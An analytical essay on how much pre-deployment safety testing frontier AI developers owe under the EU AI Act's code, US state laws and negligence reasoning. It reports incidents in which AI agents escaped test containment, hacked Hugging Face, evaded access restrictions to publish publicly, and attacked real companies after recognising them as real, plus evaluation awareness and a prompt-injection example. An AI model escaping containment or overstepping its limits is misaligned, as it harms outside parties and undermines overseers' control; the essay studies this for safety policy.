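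The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already judged acceptable. Suppose a developer wants to release a smaller, cheaper version of last year's model. It can do so without outside evaluators if three conditions hold:

1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from increases too small to matter.
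3. It knows of no difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

This sensibly saves work, as does the rule in section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act that nobody has to repeat sound research. It also keeps the 20-day figure from becoming absurd for a developer that publishes minor updates every few weeks. However, two models with equal scores may still behave differently. The third condition also depends partly on what the developer knows, so a company that has looked less closely at its new model may find the condition easier to meet.

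The older model must normally have passed a full assessment under the Code, but any model already on the market when the Code was published also qualifies. A developer could therefore compare a new model with one from early 2025 that was never assessed under the Code. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessment it skipped for the new model.

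After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model falls under the similar-model exception. This access gives evaluators time for slower research, although the public is already using the model by then. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

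### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a proposal to delay other parts of the Act does not directly affect these powers.

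The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk.

Some of the requests followed accidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, describes two from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the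 Office's requests covered external evaluation as well as security and monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations and to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

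Checking how thoroughly a developer searched takes skilled staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The Code's lead drafters had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. Team size matters because a fine deters a company only if it expects the regulator to notice a breach. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion would face a maximum fine of $600 million. If skipping a 20-day test saves it $60 million, as in the earlier worked example, the threat of a fine alone makes skipping unprofitable only when the chance of the maximum fine is above 10%.

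### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical. All three definitions cover only "foreseeable and material" risks, so the states, like the British courts, do not expect developers to deal with wholly unforeseeable risks.

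| Law | What a large developer must do | Independent audit | Minimum amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Write, publish and follow its own safety framework | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Document and disclose how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework, and a report with each new model | From 2028 | None |

*California SB 53* (2025) contains one passage that resembles reasonable practicability. In the act's opening findings, the legislature observed that safety will partly depend on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this passage does not itself impose a duty.

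In Illinois, a developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, if at all, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Illinois encourages developers to match industry best practice in their disclosures but does not require it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

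Illinois differs from the other two states by requiring independent audits of a developer's compliance programme. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither of the others requires them. Audits improve on disclosure alone because an auditor can catch a company that promised a test and never ran it.

However, laws that hold a company to its own framework can penalise companies for promising more. Suppose one developer's framework promises 20 days of outside testing, and the company allows only 15. A competitor's framework promises "appropriate" testing, and the company allows three days. The first developer has broken its promise despite allowing five times as much testing, while an auditor would struggle to prove that the second has broken its own. This gives companies a reason to make their next framework vaguer. The states could reduce that incentive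 by setting a minimum, as the drug regulators' quota does.

Disclosure may still help indirectly. If every developer has to describe how outsiders tested its models, a court or regulator can compare the developers and ask why one did much less than the others.

### How long outside evaluators get

Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever is being tested. Like the Code, it uses a figure of at least 20 business days, but it describes this as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. This agreement is useful evidence of what testers consider adequate, though evaluators have an interest in getting more time.

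*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The table's last column converts the periods into approximate working days for comparison with the Code.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time | Working days |
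|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | At most 7 days | 5 |
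| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

None of these evaluations lasted 20 working days, and they did not get longer after the Code appeared in July 2025. The longest was METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July, four weeks before release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August.

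The table probably makes developers look somewhat worse than they are. Their own teams usually have access for longer, and many evaluations had no published duration. Some evaluators had also tested earlier models from the same company and could reuse their tests. But evaluators who have access for a week may not spend the whole week testing. The US government's evaluators had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, and red-teaming took at least two or three days of it.

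Short access is a choice about the release schedule, and developers have sometimes allowed longer. OpenAI's outside red-teamers began work on GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release, although the company did not say how long each of them had access. Google DeepMind gave its external testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests models for deception and scheming. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

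In Apollo's preliminary tests, the model often said that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about how the model would behave elsewhere without substantial new experiments. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected these experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

This was more useful than reporting good scores on Apollo's standard tests, which readers might have taken as evidence of safety. Under the Code's rule for missing evaluations, a developer in this position should treat the gap as additional uncertainty. The rule was written for companies that cannot find an evaluator, but its reasoning applies equally when an evaluator runs out of time.

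The case also shows why a fixed number of days for testing may not be enough. Tests that worked on one model may not work on its successor, and nobody can tell how long new ones will take to build until they have seen the problem. A developer can prepare for this by giving evaluators an early checkpoint and keeping some time in reserve.

### What short or shallow access misses

Evaluators who have one to three weeks with a model can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can try standard prompts and public benchmarks, but usually lack time to design new methods, build software around the model or repeat failed tests. With longer access, they are more likely to find hidden capabilities. They are also less likely to exaggerate a danger, because they can repeat a surprising result before reporting it.

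Their paper reviews published work and expert opinion, and it does not measure how many more hazards a three-day test misses than a twenty-day one. The shorter test almost certainly misses more, but the size of the difference matters when weighing cost against benefit.

Time is also only one part of access. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels, which they match to the standards of practice mentioned in the Code:

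| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the replies, with little background information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on their own data and see some of its internal signals | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Examine and alter the model's internal workings, with comprehensive information | Major advances, or releases that depend on the result |

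An evaluator's level of access can matter more than a few extra days of testing. However long it had, an evaluator with AL1 access could not use the extra training that exposed hidden abilities in the sandbagging experiments. Time matters too, since an evaluator with AL3 access would struggle to examine a model's internal workings in only three days because that work takes time to set up.

Evaluators can make better use of their time if the developer gives them background information. An evaluator that knows which topics the developer removed from the training data can concentrate on what remains, and one that sees the developer's own results can look for gaps instead of repeating the same tests. Sometimes a short statement is enough. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and giving that assurance took almost no effort.

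Wider access also has drawbacks. Evaluators might leak a company's trade secrets or its methods for blocking misuse, and the developer's staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems as other industries do, for example by bringing evaluators on site or giving them temporary accounts that expire automatically.

### Whether twenty days is too much to require

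Developers can object that 20 days exceeds the industry's current norms. If careful companies with strong safety teams give evaluators one to three weeks, a regulator that demands more would be setting a standard that nobody meets. Longer testing may also delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluators' results no longer apply to it.

Common practice is weak evidence of what is reasonably practicable when the companies that set it would have to pay to improve it. The asbestos manufacturers in *Borel* were liable even though none of them had done the testing. Signatories to the Code are in a weaker position than those manufacturers, because the Code they signed describes 20 days as appropriate in most cases.

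A changing model is a more serious problem, but developers already have a partial solution. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Evaluators can build and debug their tests on an early version, then repeat the most important ones on the final version. Most of the 20 days can then overlap with the developer's own work without delaying the release.

In the earlier worked example, the chance of a hidden hazard was 2%, the avoidable harm was $4 billion and each day's delay cost $3 million. Extending a test from eight days to 20 would cost $36 million if all the extra days delayed the release. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must allow the extra days if they raise the chance of finding the hazard by at least 4.5 percentage points. If only two of the twelve days delayed the release, the cost would fall to $6 million, and an improvement of 0.75 points would be enough.

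Nobody has published the evidence needed to say whether the extra days achieve this, but evaluators could easily collect it by recording the day of each finding. A developer would have a good argument for stopping sooner if most serious findings in a three-week evaluation came in the first few days, but could hardly defend giving the next team only three days if many came in the final week.

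## Whether the search is owed before training, before internal use or before release

Most of the access periods outside evaluators have reported fall in the weeks before a model's release. By then the developer has trained the model, stored copies of it and often let its own staff use it for months. *Edwards* requires the weighing to come before the accident, so the developer has to search before each of the steps that expose somebody to the danger.

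| Stage | What the developer can examine | Harm that could already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Smaller and earlier models | None from this model |
| During training | Checkpoints and records of the model's behaviour | Theft of a checkpoint, or a model acting outside its test environment |
| Before staff use | A nearly finished model doing realistic work | The same |
| Before release | The final version and the records of staff use | Misuse or sabotage inside the company, and attacks on outsiders |
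| After release | Real use and incident reports | All of these, and misuse by the public |

The evidence about hazards improves from one stage to the next, but the chance that the harm has already happened also rises. A developer therefore can't leave the whole search until the evidence is best, and has to search enough at each stage to justify the next step.

### Before training: forecasts from smaller models

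A developer cannot red-team a model before training it, but can train a few small models by the same recipe, measure how their abilities grow with computing power and extend the trend to the planned size. Training three models with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the planned computing power would add about 11% to the computing bill, and developers often train such models anyway to make design choices.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, urges developers to make these forecasts and to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. One reason is that training is hard to undo. A company can stop its staff using a dangerous model, but as long as it keeps the model, somebody may steal it.

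Forecasts can miss abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model must get ten independent steps right to complete a break-in. A small model that manages each step 60% of the time completes the break-in in only 0.6% of attempts, so it is more likely than not to fail every one of 100 attempts. A larger model that manages each step 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of attempts. Testers who scored only complete break-ins would be surprised by the larger model, but they could have anticipated the danger by scoring each step.

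Scoring the steps helps only with hazards that somebody has listed, because developers can't plot a trend for a tendency nobody has thought to measure. A large model may also behave in ways that small ones never did. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) gives the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability as a reason AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

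Before training, a developer can reasonably be expected to forecast the known hazards, add a margin for error and prepare security to match. It should also decide which checkpoints to test and what result would make it stop.

### During training: checkpoints

Once training has begun, the developer can test the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, which may happen during training. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

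Testing a checkpoint costs little compared with delaying a release, because training can continue while testers examine a copy. The earlier worked example assumed a 2% chance of a hidden hazard and $4 billion of avoidable harm. On those figures, and with a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to run a $500,000 test that delayed nothing if the test had even a 0.07% chance of finding the hazard, assuming it existed.

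Outsiders can contribute at this stage too. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that outside evaluators can build up expertise on scheming and use it at several companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company during internal cybersecurity tests. It had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the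 agents coordinated on an unapproved message board.

*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees were unaware of the attack for several days. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before learning whose models were responsible, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

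OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a rule requiring tests before release might never have applied to it.

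The attack also began during a search for hazards. Such a search may cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so before a developer removes a model's safeguards to see what it can do, it has to check that the test environment can contain a model at least as capable as the one it expects.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger security and monitoring. It cited the incident and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A developer arguing that it is impracticable to monitor its research models now has to explain why a competitor could do it at that price.

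### The case against testing only the final version

METR had described this problem eighteen months before the incident. Crash-testing a car before it is sold is enough because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, while keeping their tests before release.

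Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It identifies three limits of such tests:

- Some of the worst risks of losing control may arise during internal use, for example if a model tries to corrupt its successor.
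- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- The model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an evaluator inside developers, but the facts of the incident support its argument about timing. Starting the search earlier would not solve evaluation awareness, since a training checkpoint may also distinguish tests from real use.

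### Before staff use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows that tests before internal use can miss hazards. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and it behaved in ways the company's tests had not captured. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got past restrictions on outside access and published them on a public website.

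OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and began monitoring whole sessions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

Limited staff use was thus both a source of risk and a way of searching for hazards. OpenAI found the failures because few people had access and the company was monitoring their use and could stop it. A developer needs enough evidence to justify that small trial before the first employees use the model, and more evidence before it lets the whole company use the model or lets the model help build its successor.

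OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out a similar sequence. The company keeps models contained during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during staff use, and adds protection against public misuse at release. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This fits the safety duty, because each move exposes more people. But reviewers can only assess the evidence they have, so testers need enough time to gather it before each review.

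### Before and after release

Release exposes the model to criminals, many more ordinary users, and software the developer has never seen. Months of safe use by staff provide little evidence about any of these, so the developer has to test separately for deliberate misuse. It can reuse earlier results for hazards that do not depend on who is using the model, if the model has not changed much.

After release, the developer can study real conversations and incidents. The AI Security Institute recommends further testing when a developer makes a significant change, such as adding web search or letting customers fine-tune the model. A developer may also have reason to test again when others find better ways to elicit a model's capabilities.

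### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded to the companies' promises of closer access with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer but for somebody else. The letter sets five conditions: independence, several organisations with different expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same level of access as the company's highly privileged employees.

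Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

| | Open letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to highly privileged employees | Employee-like, for six METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each |
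| Publication | Time-limited redaction for a few protected interests | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of about two person-years. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Evaluators of earlier models typically reported far less time, between three and fifteen working days.

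OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements do not meet that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

Even full access would not show that a developer had searched enough, an objection summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator who has access but no time to run experiments may learn very little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. It proposes that embedded evaluators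 try to verify or disprove specific safety claims.

For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring would catch any attempt by a model to reach the internet. An evaluator could plant twenty such attempts and count how many the monitoring detected. That count, rather than the evaluator's presence, would be evidence of safety. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which should help readers judge what its findings cover.

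### A minimum wait before staff use

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed waiting period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. Until the period ended, it could use that version only for safety testing, although it could continue to train it. The rule would apply to model families substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named version early to deal with a specific incident.

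To see what this might cost, suppose that staff with the new model do research worth $1 million a day more than they could with the old one. Using the worked example's figures and a disproportion factor of 10, the wait is worth imposing if the tests have at least these chances of finding the hazard:

| Wait | Cost | Chance of finding the hazard needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $10 million | 1.25% |
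| 90 days | $90 million | 11.25% |

The first ten days are easy to justify if the developer uses them well. The other eighty are justified only if they add ten percentage points, which they might do for a model that works alone for weeks but probably would not for a modest update.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but only before a much more capable model may help to improve future ones, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day trial. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by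 about two months. Both estimates are highly uncertain and come from the same group's modelling.

Gould and Bostock consider the effect too small for a measure meant to slow AI progress, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. That small difference is an advantage when the purpose is to identify hazards, because a developer gives up relatively little while it tests.

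A fixed period is also easy to enforce. An auditor only has to check the hash and the dates, and the developer cannot argue that its model needs less time. But the period may be too long for a minor model and too short for one whose failures appear after weeks of work. A company could also wait out the period without testing much. The better rule would combine a minimum wait with a list of tests the developer must finish, however long they take.

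Completing the wait also should not prove that the developer searched enough. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz’s *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care even if they have complied with AI legislation.

The proposal would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during safety testing, because it allows such testing from the first day. Developers also have to contain the model securely during any wait before staff use.

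### Delaying only the public release

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, warns that longer tests before release may not address the greatest danger. A developer uses its newest model to help build the next one. If the newest model has harmful aims, it may pass them to its successor, which may be able to hide them from testers. Delaying public release does not interrupt this process. For instance, Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, and the public still had no access four months later.

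The post recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows internal use and development. It argues that public access lets outsiders discover what models can do and prepare for it. But it is tentative and accepts that delay probably reduces the short-term risk of misuse. Early release could also help rival developers speed up their own research.

The warning is a good reason to move part of the search earlier, but not to drop the rest. A developer that spends 20 days testing a model before its staff use it can focus its pre-release testing on public misuse and whatever has changed, without repeating the 20-day delay.

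Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require 90 days of public use before a model may help to build its successor. Public use would expose hazards that a small staff might never encounter. But it would expose them through harm to the public, so it could not replace a search, before release, for ways the model could be catastrophically misused.

### How competition affects what is practicable

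*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's argument that a developer can fall behind competitors if it holds back alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, and described this risk as a drawback of the decision.

A rule that applied to all developers would reduce this cost. A company that waits alone can lose customers to its competitors, but if every company has to wait, and each successor model also arrives later, most sales are only postponed. In the earlier example, this cut the cost of a twenty-day delay from $60 million to about $6 million. The lower cost of delay makes more searching reasonably practicable, even if the tests themselves cost the same.

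A national rule cannot bind foreign competitors, so developers that follow it would still lose some ground to them. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown would provide enough time to make the risk very small, and wants an international agreement.

Even without a common rule, what one developer does voluntarily affects what others can plausibly call impracticable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy responsible practices partly to attract staff. If Anthropic's 14-day wait works and a regulator comes to treat it as good practice, rivals will have to justify doing less. That would also protect Anthropic from losing business to companies that refuse to wait.

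## When a hazard found later shows that the search was too small

A developer will miss some hazards however early it starts looking. After an accident, somebody has to decide whether the developer looked hard enough. The accident is evidence that it did not, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common poor searches are.

As an invented example, suppose 2% of new models have a certain serious hazard. A thorough search detects the hazard in 90% of the models that have it, and a poor search detects it in 10%. The thorough search would then find nothing in 98.2% of all models, and the poor search would find nothing in 99.8%, so finding nothing is little evidence of which kind of search the developer ran.

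A missed hazard is more informative, because a poor search misses a hazard in 1.8% of models and a thorough search in 0.2%. If half of all developers search thoroughly, a missed hazard means a 90% chance that the search was poor. If 95% of them do, the chance is 32%, so most missed hazards come from thorough searches.

Years without reports of a hazard can also be misleading. Horvath's *Medical Device Dangers* (2026) gives the example of the power morcellator, a surgical tool that cuts up tissue so that a surgeon can remove it. For 22 years after American regulators first cleared such devices, nobody reported that they could spread cancer cells.

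### Four questions

A fairer test asks four questions about the search itself:

1. Was this kind of hazard in view at the time?
2. Would a further search have found it?
3. What would that search have cost?
4. Would the finding have changed what was done?

The search was too small if the hazard was foreseeable, further searching would probably have found it without grossly disproportionate effort or expense, and a careful developer would have acted differently after finding it.

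A hazard was in view if the developer knew of it, or had constructive knowledge of it, in terms specific enough to suggest a test. For example, "the agent may obey instructions hidden in a document" meets this standard, while "the agent may misbehave" is too general to suggest a test.

The second question is easy to abuse because, after an accident, anyone can name a search that would have found the hazard, such as typing in the exact prompt that caused the harm. The search must be one that somebody could have chosen without knowing about the hazard, using methods available at the time. A simulated launch would have exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but that counts against a developer only if it could have run such a simulation before release.

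Answering the third question requires comparing the cost with what the search was worth when the developer decided against it. The fourth question, like *r* in the cost formula, is about what a developer that met its duty to control hazards would have done.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that victims will often be unable to show that more testing would have prevented their injury, because nobody can trace the cause through an opaque model. Ramakrishnan (2026) replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

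The two also disagree about hazards that nobody could have predicted. Weil thinks negligence law cannot cover them, because the developer had no reasonable precaution to take. Ramakrishnan thinks that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. The four questions apply only to the search, so a developer could search well enough and still be wrong to release the model.

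### A cheap check and a one-in-a-billion failure

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads customers' invoices. The company tests whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in documents, then lets the agent send email without repeating the test. Within a week, a thief hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent emails him a customer's payroll.

The company knew this hazard was possible, since it had tested for it before. Repeating the test would have cost $5,000 and had an 80% chance of exposing the flaw, and the company could have held back the email feature until it had a fix. If the chance of the flaw was 10% and the harm was $20 million, 90% of it avoidable, the test would have prevented about $1.4 million in expected harm. The search was therefore too small at any disproportion factor, even if no thief had turned up.

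Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a medicine, and he is badly injured. The model makes such a mistake once in a billion medical conversations, which is about as many as it will have before its developer replaces it. The developer had foreseen that the model might give dangerous medical advice, and had tested a million conversations without finding an error of this kind, but a test of that size had only a 0.1% chance of including one.

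The rule of three implies that the developer would have needed to test three billion conversations for a 95% chance of finding a flaw that appears once in a billion. If each conversation costs one cent to generate and grade, that search would have cost $30 million. Suppose the developer had estimated that there was a 50% chance of such a flaw, that it would cause $5 million in harm, and that finding it would avoid 80% of that harm. The larger search was then worth $1.9 million, which justifies spending up to $19 million if the cost may be 10 times the benefit. The search would have cost more than that, so the developer did not have to run it, even though the flaw later led to an injury.

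The answer would change if one bad reply could kill thousands of people. It might also change if the developer had a cheaper method, such as the extrapolation from small samples that Jones and colleagues tested. The third question is therefore about the cheapest search that would probably have found the hazard, which may not be a bigger version of the one the developer ran.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

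In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its safety tests had harmed outsiders. Its models, running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions, had been attempting capture-the-flag exercises built by a partner, Irregular. The prompts described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

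Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems | Took them for part of the exercise, but tried eight times to abandon the task |
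| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it realised |

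Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. It examined 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents by the next day. That review missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The four questions must be answered separately for the open internet connection and for the models' disposition to attack real systems. The harm was to computer systems and data, not to anyone's health, so this section applies the standard by analogy and does not predict a prosecution under the 1974 Act.

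Anthropic had already considered the hazard of an open internet connection, since it meant the exercises to be isolated and told the models that they were. Trying to load a public web page from a test machine would probably have exposed the mistake within minutes, at almost no cost. Finding it earlier would also have changed what happened, because Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw signs of internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand, monitoring the logs live or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have helped. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that cybersecurity fundamentals three decades old still decide such cases.

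In Anthropic's defence, a specialist partner had built the environments, and neither company knew about the fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent failures by models. The attacks occurred in only seven runs. Anthropic also looked for them voluntarily and published what it found, even though the two victims it had reached by July had noticed nothing.

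Those are good reasons to trust the company's later conduct, but they do not excuse the missing check. Without it, the search for this hazard was too small. A developer can reasonably rely on a specialist to design a realistic exercise, but it has much less reason to rely on one for a fact its own staff could verify in minutes, especially before leaving models without safeguards to attack targets for 10 to 34 hours.

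The models' behaviour is a harder case. Anthropic had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company points out that a model might misbehave under a vast range of conditions, and that nobody yet knows how to build tests that represent real use. On this view, it missed one unusual combination of conditions among very many.

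However, Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of both faults behind the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to support a preferred action, and reckless pursuit of a task. In March 2026, before three of the four incidents, METR (2026) had also questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, partly because evaluation awareness might weaken its results. Anthropic therefore had evidence of this kind of hazard, though not of the exact situation.

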